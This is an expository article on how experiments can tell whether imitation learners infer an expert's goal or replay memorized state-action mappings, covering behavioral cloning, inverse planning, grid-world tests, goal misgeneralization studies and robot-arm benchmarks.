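# Tests that separate goal inference from memorized state-action mappings in imitation learners

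## Imitation learners and the two explanations of their success

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the imitation learner, learns a task from records of an expert doing it well. The expert may be a person driving a car or steering a robot arm by remote control, but it is often another computer program that is too slow or too specialized to use directly. The records contain what the expert saw and did, but not the expert's reasons, and training adjusts the learner until it acts as the expert did.

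An imitation learner's success has at least two possible explanations. Training may have taught it to infer the expert's goal and act to achieve it. Or it may have memorized which action went with each situation, and the situations it meets are close enough to the memorized ones. The two can look the same until something changes, such as when a warehouse moves its loading bay and a delivery robot that memorized its actions keeps driving to the old one.

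### States, actions, policies and goals

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In chess, it includes where the pieces stand and whose turn it is. An action is a move available in that state. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The expert and the learner each have a policy, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the learner's task as approximating the expert's policy from a dataset of the expert's behavior.

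A trajectory is the ordered list of states and actions from one run of the expert through the task. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, use "demonstration" only for a single state-action pair, while *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses it for the whole recorded sequence. The wider sense is more convenient and causes no problems, since training commonly splits the sequences into separate pairs anyway.

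In ordinary speech, a goal is something a person has in mind. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) instead defines a goal as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to every step based on the state before, the action, and the state after. A policy is optimal for a goal when no other policy has a higher expected total reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. This definition lets us ask which goals a sequence of actions would serve, whoever or whatever produced it, and there are nearly always several.

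### How behavioral cloning trains a policy

Behavioral cloning is the earliest and simplest way to train an imitation learner. It turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning: the state is the input, the expert's action is the correct label, and the learner is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that outputs a probability for each action. Given $N$ recorded pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, training looks for the parameters that make the following loss as small as possible:

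$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

*Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, gives the loss in this form. The term $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the learner's policy assigns to the action the expert took. Suppose there are four possible moves and the expert went right. A learner that gave "right" a probability of 0.25, a random guess, has a loss of about 1.39 on that pair. At a probability of 0.9 the loss falls to about 0.11, and at 0.01 it rises to about 4.6, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, minimizing the average loss means choosing the policy under which the expert's recorded choices were most probable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) bases its analysis on this reading, treating minimization of the loss as maximum likelihood estimation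 of the distribution of the expert's trajectories.

The formula has no term for the expert's goal. Likewise, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines behavioral cloning as learning a mapping from states to actions without explicitly modeling a reward function. The formula also has no term for states outside the record, so two policies that give the same probabilities in every recorded state have equal losses, however much they differ elsewhere.

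Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI* that low imitation error does not ensure success once the policy runs on its own, because a small error can carry the learner into a state that no demonstration covers, where it makes further errors. Running the learner on the task and counting successes is a stricter measure, but it does not show why the learner acts as it does.

Inverse reinforcement learning methods model the goal. They look for a reward function that would explain the expert's behavior, then train a policy to pursue it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the contrast as one between learning "how" the expert acts and learning "why". But behavioral cloning doesn't necessarily produce memorizers, nor does inverse reinforcement learning necessarily produce goal-pursuers. Any internal computation that ends in the expert's action lowers the cloning loss. Representing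 where the target is and how to reach it may be easier than storing thousands of separate cases, and training can then settle on that representation. Knowing the training method isn't enough to tell what the trained network computes, so people have to run experiments.

### The two accounts and the ground between them

On the inverse-planning account, the learner infers the expert's goal and chooses actions that serve it in the present situation. Planning derives actions from a goal, and the inference works backward from the expert's actions to a goal that would explain them. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, credit earlier work by Baker and colleagues with showing that an observer who models people as rational planners can compute their intentions from their actions.

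On the pattern-matching account, the learner recalls or interpolates actions from similar training situations without using a goal. Because it interpolates, it can act correctly in situations it has never encountered. For example, a network trained on an expert who turned left at two junctions will probably turn left at a third that resembles both.

These two explanations are the ends of a range, and much of what real networks do probably falls between them. A cue rule is a simple reaction to a visible feature, such as stepping toward an apple. It needs no stored cases or planning, yet in an open room it would still work after somebody moved the apple. A proxy goal fits the training examples as well as the intended goal but differs from it elsewhere, so a learner with a proxy goal may plan well toward the wrong outcome. An amortized planner is a network that returns a planner's answers in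 one pass, without searching when it is used.

Some systems are hard to classify as either reacting to inputs or pursuing a goal, as two examples from Orseau and colleagues, whose paper builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, show. A thermostat can be described as a reaction (if it is colder than the setting, start heating) or as the pursuit of a goal (keep the room near the setting), and the two descriptions are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, chooses strong moves even without its search procedure. Mechanically, it is a huge list of numbers that turns a board into a move, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description.

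They then calculated which description fit better. A triangle moved about a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A "device" was a table that gave an action for each combination of the last move and the kind of cell directly ahead. An "agent" was one of four goals, one per balloon, plus a planner that mostly took a best step toward it. For each recorded path, they computed the probability of the moves under the whole set of devices and under the whole set of agents. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, devices fit far better, with a negative log-probability of 18.0 against 37.5 for agents (lower is better). When it went straight to the magenta balloon, agents fit better, at 11.3 against 18.2, or odds of roughly 900 to 1.

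Those odds are weaker evidence about imitation learners than they look, because the tables had no access to the triangle's position. A table that did could reproduce the route to the balloon move for move. The calculation would penalize that table for needing many more entries, but the result would then show which description of the behavior is most economical, and a trained network need not be economical in the same way. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective because it depends on the observer's assumptions and background knowledge.

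### A grid in which every explanation fits

A small example illustrates the difficulty. In a five-by-five grid with no inner walls, an apple lies in the third row of the rightmost column in every demonstration. The expert can step up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it steps into the outer edge. It walks right until it reaches the last column, then goes up or down to the apple.

The expert starts once from each cell of the left column. These five runs contain 26 state-action pairs and together visit all 24 cells other than the apple's. The expert steps right in 20 of those cells, down in the two above the apple, and up in the two below it.

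A learner might have acquired policies such as these four. The first goes to the apple by a shortest path, taking sideways steps first. The second goes to the third cell of the last column, whatever is there. The third is a list of 24 entries that repeats what the expert did in each cell. The fourth is a cue rule that steps toward the apple, sideways before up or down. All four choose the expert's action in all 24 cells. If each gives that action a probability of one, each has a loss of exactly zero and reaches the apple from every start, and recording the same five runs another thousand times would not change these results.

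The two explanations make the observed moves equally probable, so the likelihood ratio between them is one and the observations don't change the odds. If a trained network learns one of these policies rather than another, the cause is its architecture, starting parameters or training procedure, because the demonstrations fit each policy equally well.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a name for a layout like this. They call a particular layout a level, and a level $\ell$ is non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal:

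$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\text{proxy}}(\pi; \ell) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\text{true}}(\pi; \ell)$$

Here $V$ is a policy's expected reward in that level. The two sets are identical in the grid when the proxy is "reach the third cell of the last column" and the true goal is "reach the apple".

The success score has some value because some learners do fail here. A policy that always steps right agrees with the expert in 20 of 24 cells, or 83 percent, but its success score is low because it reaches the apple only from the four cells to the apple's left in the same row. A good score rules out policies this weak, but not the more capable rivals.

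Testing a learner in states it has never met helps only if the two explanations predict different actions there. Suppose the run that started in the second row is removed from the training data, so that four cells of that row no longer appear in it. In the rows directly above and below, the expert stepped right in the same columns, so a learner that interpolates will step right in the missing cells, and so will one whose goal is the apple. Moving the apple would make the predictions differ. Standard benchmarks often don't even include unfamiliar states. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, found that several of the most common ones vary so little between training and test that, in some, replaying the expert's actions scores about as well as the expert.

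### Where the information about the goal sits

What an experimenter can hope to find out depends on how the goal, if there is one, could have reached the learner at all.

In the apple grid, the goal is the same in every training example, so nothing in the input varies with it. An experimenter can later change the grid to see whether the learner heads for the apple, heads for the old cell, or repeats its old moves. It would be a mistake to count the old cell as a wrong inference, because the demonstrations supported it just as well as the apple. Choosing it shows only that the learner did not generalize as its designer intended.

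A few exceptions in training may not fix this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for finding the cheese. They prove that if levels with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough in training, some policy that pursues the corner in every level comes within a small tolerance of the best achievable training reward. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy, and their learners train on rewards rather than an expert's actions. But rare exceptions also add little to the loss in cloning. If one recorded pair in a thousand shows the expert going somewhere else, and the learner gives that action a probability of 0.01, the pair adds about 0.005 to the average loss.

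In other cases, the goal changes from one demonstration to the next and the learner can see it, either in the scene (the apple lies in a different cell each time) or in an instruction. Gao and colleagues write the cloning loss for this case with $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)$, where $h$ is the history of the learner's observations and $g$ is its assigned task. In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025), for example, a cloned policy learned optimal routes through four indoor scenes with the goal as an input. The experiment used start-goal pairs from training to check for memorization, and new pairs in the same scenes to check whether the policy could find paths between new locations.

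When the goal is visible, an experimenter can change it while holding everything else fixed and see whether the learner's action changes as it should. This tests whether the learner uses the goal. It is a weaker test of whether the learner infers goals, because the learner has nothing left to infer when it acts. It had to learn in training what the sign means, for instance that the apple marks the place to go. In an open grid, a learner can also pass by following a cue rule, without any planning.

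The third possibility is that the goal is hidden and can be inferred only from a demonstrator's earlier actions. Suppose a grid has an apple in the top-right corner and a pear in the bottom-right, and a demonstrator who wants one of them starts from the middle of the left edge. It takes a best step nine times in ten, choosing at random when two steps are equally good, and errs otherwise. If its first step is to the right, an observer learns nothing about the goal, because that step is equally good for both fruits. If its second step is up, that step had a probability of 0.45 if the demonstrator wants the apple and 0.05 if it wants the pear. An observer who initially considered both goals equally likely should now assign the apple a probability of 90 percent, and nearly 99 percent after another step up.

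Here goal inference in the full sense can be tested. The experimenter can show the learner the same grid with the same two fruits, vary only the earlier actions, and check whether its choice follows those actions and becomes more certain as they accumulate. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) reports that the learner's probabilities over possible goals concentrated on the true one as it observed more of a demonstration. But the system was designed to infer goals, so the result shows that a learner can do this without showing that ordinary cloning leads to it.

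Even when the demonstrator's goal is hidden, a learner may succeed without inferring it, as the first experiment in *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) illustrates. The network watches an agent in past episodes and predicts what it will do in a new grid, without having to imitate it. The agents in this experiment had no goals, only fixed probabilities of stepping in each direction. The network saw between zero and ten of an agent's earlier moves, and its predictions came close to the best that Bayesian inference allows. An observer can make such predictions by noticing, for example, that an agent tends to go left. In a second experiment the agents planned their routes to objects, and Rabinowitz and colleagues report that the network learned to infer their goals. To distinguish goal inference from counting habits, a test needs cases where the demonstrator's earlier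 moves point to a goal that now lies in a different direction.

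## What each explanation predicts when the situation changes

A test can separate the two accounts only if each makes a definite prediction about a situation absent from the demonstrations. The inverse-planning account does so once researchers specify how the learner infers a goal and plans to reach it. The pattern-matching account predicts nothing until they specify which situations count as similar, even though it looks simpler.

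### Inferring the goal and planning again

Goal inference needs a model of how an expert with a given goal behaves. Write $g$ for a possible goal and $w$ for the layout of walls and objects. The value $Q_{g,w}(s,a)$ is the total reward that an expert with goal $g$ can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. The model assumes that the expert usually takes the better action but sometimes errs:

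$$P(a \mid s, g, w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_{g,w}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{g,w}(s,a')\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the expert is. At zero, the expert chooses at random, and at high values, the expert almost always takes the best action.

In the apple grid, the apple is at (5,3), counting columns from the left and rows from the bottom. Each step has a reward of −1, so an action's value is minus the length of the shortest route that begins with it. For an expert at (3,3), stepping right has a value of −2, and any other step has a value of −4 because it makes the route two steps longer. With $\beta = 2$, the expert steps right with probability 0.95.

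Bayes' rule turns this model around. If $D$ stands for the $N$ recorded state-action pairs, the probability of a goal given the demonstrations is proportional to its prior probability times the product of the action probabilities:

$$P(g \mid D) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i \mid s_i, g, w_i)$$

Suppose the expert's goal is either the apple or the top-right corner, (5,5), with equal priors, and the expert walks two cells to the right from (3,3). If it wants the apple, both steps are the best available, and their joint probability is 0.90. If it wants the corner, a step up would have been just as good each time, so the joint probability is only 0.24. The posterior probability that it wants the apple is therefore 0.79.

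Now the layout changes to $w'$, and the learner plans for the goal it has inferred. If it is still unsure of the goal, it can average over the candidates:

$$P(a \mid s, w', D) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid D)\, P(a \mid s, g, w')$$

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe use this kind of average in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* to predict the path another person will take. For a learner that has to act for itself, Ramachandran and Amir prove in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it minimizes expected loss by averaging the rewards instead and planning once for the averaged reward. The two rules can lead to different actions. Suppose the learner is at (3,3), the apple is at (2,3), and the learner considers the apple and the apple's old cell equally likely to be the goal. If it averages over actions, it goes each way about half the time. Under the averaged reward, both cells are worth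 the same and the apple is nearer, so a good planner goes left every time.

Both rules assume that the learner knows how the new layout works. A learner that has never encountered an inner wall has no evidence that such walls block movement, so it could infer the goal correctly and still plan a route through one.

These formulas combine ideas from several papers. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave methods for inferring a reward function from an expert's observed behavior, assuming that the behavior was optimal. The exponential rule relaxes that assumption. Ramachandran and Amir apply the rule to each of the expert's actions, as above. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to whole routes, making a route's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

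The difference matters when several routes are equally good. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, two of three such routes begin along the same road. Their rule gives each route a probability of one third, while the per-action rule gives one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others. A tester can mostly avoid this issue by choosing cells where one action is clearly best, because both rules favor that action.

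Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the account on people. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze toward one of three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. In some mazes the dot had to go around a solid wall to reach either goal A or goal B, and people rated the two about equally until the dot had passed the wall. In others the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the dot made the same moves around the wall instead of using the gap, people rated B as less likely well before the dot turned toward either goal.

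Those participants were predicting someone else's behavior, but an imitator must also act. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe an experiment closer to imitation, by the psychologist György Gergely and colleagues. Infants watched an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. Her hands were free for one group, while for the other she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, most infants in the hands-free group pressed the box with their heads, but only a few in the blanket group did, and the rest used their hands. A learner that only recalled the demonstrated action would have used its head in both cases. An inverse planner would treat the head press as evidence of an unusual goal only if the adult could easily have used her hands.

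### Recall depends on what counts as similar

Let $x$ be the new situation, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the recorded situations, and $d$ a measure of how much two situations differ. The simplest form of the pattern-matching account is nearest-neighbor recall, in which the learner finds the closest recorded situation and repeats its action:

$$\pi(x) = a_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_i \; d(x, x_i)$$

A smoother version averages the actions recorded in several nearby situations. Either way, $d$ does most of the work.

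Two changes to the apple grid show how much. In both, the agent stands at (3,3), where the expert always stepped right. Test A moves the apple to (1,3), two cells to the agent's left. Test B leaves the apple at (5,3) but blocks cells (4,1), (4,2) and (4,3), so that the only way to the apple leads over the top of the wall. The records are the five demonstration runs from before, in which the apple was always at (5,3) and the grid had no inner walls. Here is what recall predicts under three measures:

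| What the measure compares | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's position | right | right, into the wall |
| Where the apple is relative to the agent | up or down | right, into the wall |
| Mainly whether something blocks the way right | right | up or down |

If the measure compares the agent's position, the recorded visit to (3,3) matches exactly and the learner steps right in both tests. If it compares where the apple is relative to the agent, Test A has no exact match, because the apple was never to the expert's left. The closest records by straight-line distance have the apple one cell directly above or below the expert, who stepped up or down, so the learner does the same. If the measure mainly compares whether the way right is blocked, Test B matches records from the last column, where the outer edge blocked the expert, who went up or down. If the learner goes up, it will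 complete the detour, because each later cell on the route resembles one where the expert made the move the detour requires.

So a learner without any goal can get round the wall, and a defender of the pattern-matching account can explain almost any result if they can choose the measure after the test. Research on animal learning has had a similar problem. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes how theorists revised associative accounts, which explain behavior by learned links between cues and rewards, to cover findings that seemed to require an understanding of causes. The revised accounts often needed more sophisticated information processing, and it became unclear whether they were still associative. An experimenter can avoid this problem by fixing the measure, or a short list of measures, before running the test.

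Plain recall cannot produce a step left in this grid, whatever measure is chosen, because the expert never took one. A step left in Test A is therefore strong evidence against recall, but a failure to step left is harder to interpret. Cloning gave the network no examples in which "left" was correct, so even a network that represents the apple's position may rarely step left.

The better remedy is to add demonstrations from other tasks or layouts in which the expert steps left, so that the action is familiar. Moving the apple to (3,5) instead would require a step up, which the expert did take elsewhere, but it would also put the apple two cells above the agent, as it was when the expert stood at (5,1). A learner that recalls actions by relative position would then pass the test too.

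### Two tests that separate four policies

From here on, let the memorizer compare the agent's position. Its three rivals are a planner whose goal is the old cell, a planner whose goal is the apple, and a cue rule that steps toward the apple whether or not something is in the way. Both planners know that walls block movement. All four step right from (3,3) in the original grid, and their first moves in the tests are:

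| Policy | Test A: apple moved | Test B: way blocked | Both changes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizer | right | right, into the wall | right, into the wall |
| Planner, goal is the old cell | right | up | up |
| Planner, goal is the apple | left | up | left |
| Cue rule | left | right, into the wall | left |

Test A shows whether the learner follows the apple, but it cannot separate the memorizer from the old-cell planner, or the apple planner from the cue rule. Test B shows whether the learner plans a way around an obstacle, but it cannot separate the two planners, which both go up, or the other two policies, which both walk into the wall. Each policy makes a different pair of moves across the two tests, so the results together distinguish all four.

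Making both changes in a single trial does not distinguish the apple planner from the cue rule. The apple is now on the left and the wall on the right, so neither policy has to deal with the wall.

A single trial can separate all four explanations if there are obstacles on both sides of the agent. In this layout, the apple is at (1,3), a wall at (2,1), (2,2) and (2,3) is on the agent's left, and a wall at (4,3), (4,4) and (4,5) is on its right. The apple planner must go up, the old-cell planner must go down, the cue rule walks into the left wall, and the memorizer walks into the right wall. However, this layout differs much more from the demonstrations than Test A or Test B does, so if the learner behaves oddly, the experimenter cannot tell which change was responsible.

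A diagnostic trial is a test situation in which the rival accounts predict different actions, so whether a trial is diagnostic depends on which accounts are being compared. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly call a level distinguishing when at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best achievable true reward by more than a chosen amount. One such policy is enough because others that are optimal for the proxy may do well on the true goal by luck. Even in a diagnostic trial, the accounts may not differ on the first move. If the apple moves to (5,5), the two planners end up in different cells, but a first step to the right is optimal for both.

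Real learners are also noisy, which affects some tests more than others. In Test A, with $\beta = 2$, the apple planner steps left with probability 0.95 and the old-cell planner with probability 0.017, so one step left multiplies the odds of the apple planner over the old-cell planner by about 55.

Test B is less clear-cut. Walking into the wall wastes one step, while moving down or left wastes two, so a noisy planner walks into the wall more often than it makes either of the other mistakes. At the same $\beta$, it goes up with probability 0.85 and walks into the wall with probability 0.12, so a single bump does not rule out planning. The planner would bump into the wall twice in a row only about 1 percent of the time, whereas the memorizer and the cue rule, if they act without noise, will keep walking into it because their input has not changed.

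Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum faced the same design problem in their study of people. They compared inverse planning with a simple heuristic that the goal is probably the object the agent has just moved toward. The heuristic and the planning models gave similar answers for many paths, so the experiment included more complicated paths on which they differed. The model that best explained people's ratings in the maze experiment used the whole path and allowed the goal to change occasionally.

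Researchers have also used changed layouts to test for cue rules in animals. In the trap-tube task, an animal uses a stick to push food out of a transparent tube, and the food falls into a trap if the animal pushes from the wrong end. An animal might succeed by following a rule about how far the food is from each opening. Torresan and Baltieri report that some chimpanzees chose the correct end almost at once in different versions of the tube, which suggests that they were not using such a rule. Other researchers dispute that the chimpanzees understood the causes. As in the grid, the variations matter because a rule based on distance can work in one version and fail in another.

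### Goals that the demonstrations cannot tell apart

The demonstrations support the old-cell planner's goal as well as the apple planner's, and Bayes' rule shows what follows. As long as the apple is at (5,3), every action has the same value for both goals, so the action probabilities cancel:

$$\frac{P(\text{apple} \mid D)}{P(\text{old cell} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{apple})}{P(\text{old cell})}$$

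A perfect goal inferrer whose prior made places twice as likely as objects to be goals would therefore go to the old cell in Test A. In a trained network, the architecture and training procedure act as the prior, and the experimenter usually does not know whether they favor places or objects.

Something similar can happen when a system learns from rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end. The paper counts behavior as goal misgeneralization only if it earns little reward and is more probable under a set of goal-directed policies than under a set of unoptimized ones. In Test A, both the old-cell planner and the memorizer step right, which earns nothing, so that step doesn't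 show whether the learner can act competently toward a goal. Test B provides that evidence.

Inverse reinforcement learning has had the same ambiguity from the beginning. Ng and Russell identify as a key issue that many reward functions fit one policy, and suggest preferring a reward that makes the observed policy stand out from worse ones. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the demonstrations are optimal even under a reward of zero everywhere, because every behavior is. Better data from the same environment may not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward remains unidentifiable even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behavior.

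Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes experimental unidentifiability, which an observer can resolve by watching the same agent in other environments, from representational unidentifiability, which no experiment can resolve. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change the best action in any environment, so experiments can't detect the change and don't need to. The ambiguity between the apple and the old cell is experimental, because moving the apple makes the best actions for the two goals differ. Amin and Singh also show that if the experimenter can choose any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

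Later research has examined how much variety is enough. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that one environment can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited feedback, and that the amount of ambiguity depends on the layout. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier studies found that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state) can resolve the ambiguity. This result holds for experts that act with a particular kind of randomness.

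The environments must be sufficiently different to distinguish the possible goals. Adding walls changes the dynamics, but if the apple stays at (5,3), an expert who wants the apple and one who wants to reach that cell will take the same detours. Even demonstrations in 200 such mazes would not show which goal the expert has.

Success after a change of layout therefore doesn't show that a learner has the intended goal. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) carries out the replanning step explicitly. The researchers recovered a reward function from an expert's policy, then computed the best policy for that reward in a "Blocked Gridworld" and a "Sticky Gridworld". Their method came close to optimal performance in both. A learner that passes Test B has handled this kind of change, but it would have passed with either goal.

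If the apple moves during training, a perfect goal inferrer needs very few examples to tell whether the expert's goal is the apple or its old cell. Suppose that in one recorded pair among a thousand the apple is at (1,3) and the expert at (3,3) steps left. With $\beta = 2$, this pair multiplies the odds for the apple by about 55, and the other 999 leave the odds unchanged because they fit both goals equally well. A network trained by cloning can nearly ignore the exception because it adds so little to the loss. An experimenter could vary the number of exceptions to find how many the learner needs before it follows the apple. A learner that needs hundreds is not updating by Bayes' rule, unless it began with a very strong prior for the old cell.

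### What an amortized planner predicts

Unlike the planners in the table, an amortized planner does not search for a route, so its choices depend on what its training covered. Where the training examples were dense, it should choose as a planner would, even in layouts it has never encountered. Further from those examples, its choices should get worse, but no particular pattern is guaranteed. It may step toward the apple, repeat the most common action or do something else.

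If the apple never moved and the grid never had inner walls in training, Tests A and B both fall outside what an amortized planner has learned, and it may behave like any of the four policies. An agent that walks into the wall in Test B could then be either a memorizer or an amortized planner that has never encountered a wall. The tests become informative about amortized planning when the training demonstrations include many apple positions and many walls, and the experimenter reserves some combinations for testing.

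A five-by-five grid with one agent, one apple and three blocked cells has 1,062,600 possible arrangements. If a network trained on 10,000 of them chose well in nearly all the rest, it could not have done so by repeating stored cases exactly, since it would have stored fewer than one in a hundred. It might still have interpolated between similar arrangements, and interpolation and amortized planning produce increasingly similar behavior as training covers more of the arrangements. Arrangements whose closest training examples call for a different action are informative because an amortized planner should still tend to choose well in them, while nearest-neighbor recall will fail.

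Experimenters can distinguish an amortized planner from one that searches by keeping route length fixed and varying how common similar layouts were in training. A planner that searches and knows how walls work should do about equally well on common and rare layouts, while an amortized planner should do worse on the rare ones. Accuracy that falls as routes get longer is poor evidence of amortization, because a searching planner with limited computing time will also do worse on longer routes.

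## Moving the goal

To find out whether a reach is for an object or for a place, an experimenter can move the object and watch where the hand goes. Amanda Woodward used this approach with infants in *Infants Selectively Encode the Goal Object of an Actor's Reach* (1998). Two toys stood side by side on a small stage, and an infant watched an actor reach repeatedly for the same one until the infant lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In the trials that followed, the actor reached either along the old path to the other toy or along a new path to the original toy.

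Infants tend to look longer at events that seem new to them. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped the other toy, even though her arm moved as it had before, which suggests they had encoded the reach more by its target than by its path. Six-month-olds did the same, and five-month-olds showed a weaker effect. When a rod rather than a hand touched the toy, the nine-month-olds' preference disappeared, so they were probably not just reacting to which toy was touched.

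These infants only watched, so the experiment shows how they understood another person's action rather than how a learner chooses its own. The same swap also works on an imitator, and the experimenter can record where the imitator goes instead of measuring looking times.

### How to run the test

The experimenter first confirms that the learner succeeds in the original scene, since a learner that fails there will probably fail anywhere. The experimenter then moves the goal object and leaves everything else unchanged, including the learner's starting position, the other objects and the instruction.

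An experimenter can move the goal by swapping it with another object or by placing it in an empty spot. A swap keeps the same places occupied, so the scene still looks familiar, and a learner that returns to the old place picks up the wrong object, which is easy to record. But the goal now stands where another object used to be, and the learner may go there for reasons unrelated to the goal. Moving the goal to an empty spot avoids this problem but leaves a gap in the scene that the learner has never encountered. The experimenter can also remove the goal or replace it with something else. No reach is correct then, so the trial shows only whether the learner needs to see the goal before it will reach.

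The experimenter then records the learner's whole route as well as whether it succeeds. A success score gives zero to any learner that misses the moved goal, whether it went to the old place, stopped halfway, or reached the right object and dropped it. The whole route is needed because the first move alone could not distinguish the memorizer from the old-cell planner in Test A.

### Coins, cheese and gems

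Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind on neural networks. Their agents learned from reward by trial and error, with no expert to copy, so the results are not evidence about imitation learners. The controls are still useful in any test that moves the goal.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. Agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end generally ran past it when it was moved, but they sometimes picked it up because it was in their path. The researchers therefore calculated how often an agent would hit the coin if it couldn't see it. Without this base rate, an experimenter would count every accidental pickup as evidence that the agent was seeking the coin. The comparison also showed that the trained agents were not completely indifferent to the coin, since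 they missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization reduced it further. This might not help a cloned policy as much. An agent that learns from reward gets no reward in a level where it misses the coin, but a rare exception among an expert's recorded actions barely changes the cloning loss.

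Moving the goal can show that a learner was not following the object, but it may not show what the learner was following instead. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got that far, which is consistent with a learned rule of moving right but not with one of going to the wall.

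They also trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. In further training runs, they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

A second maze experiment removed location as a clue. In training, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test, the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent could match either the shape or the color of its old goal. It went to the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Nothing in training had favored color over shape, since the two had always occurred together.

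### Why the journey to the old place matters

A mouse that goes to the empty corner has failed, but memorized moves are a poor explanation of how it got there. The algorithm that generates these mazes leaves only one route between any two points, and the route differs from maze to maze. If the route has 15 two-way forks, a series of turns memorized in another maze would get them all right by luck about once in 33,000 attempts. Memorizing a move for each cell would work no better, because the walls have moved. To reach the corner reliably, the mouse has to use the current maze's walls to choose moves that lead there. We would expect this behavior from a mouse with a proxy goal, whether its network searches for the route or produces a planner's answer in one pass.

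Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a simulated policy that can follow only one route. If it starts elsewhere, it moves at random until it crosses that route, then follows it to the end.

CoinRun provides weaker evidence of a goal because an agent could reach the end of most levels with a few reactions, such as running right and jumping over obstacles. Passing through the wall fits these reactions as well as it fits the goal of getting as far right as possible. The maze result is convincing because the route to the corner often leads away from it for a while, and a simple habit of moving up and right would get stuck in a dead end.

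A return to the goal's old location is evidence for a proxy goal only if getting there takes some competence. If the scene and the starting position are the same as in training, the imitator can get there by replaying the recorded motion. Most of the robot experiments have this limitation.

### LIBERO-PRO and the arms that reach for nothing

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. Many developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as picking up a bottle of salad dressing and putting it in a basket.

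Models often score above 90 percent on LIBERO. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that these scores mean little, because a test task has the same instruction, objects, background and success condition as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little to see. They built a version with larger changes and tested three models on it: the open-source OpenVLA, and pi0 and pi0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence.

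OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5 all depended heavily on where the object was. OpenVLA and pi0 never succeeded once the object was more than about 0.2 units from its usual place, while pi0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4 units. In the main experiment, with 50 attempts at each task, pi0.5 succeeded 38 percent of the time on the LIBERO-Goal tasks after the objects had moved, and the other two scored zero. Even small shifts could send the arm to where the object had been in training.

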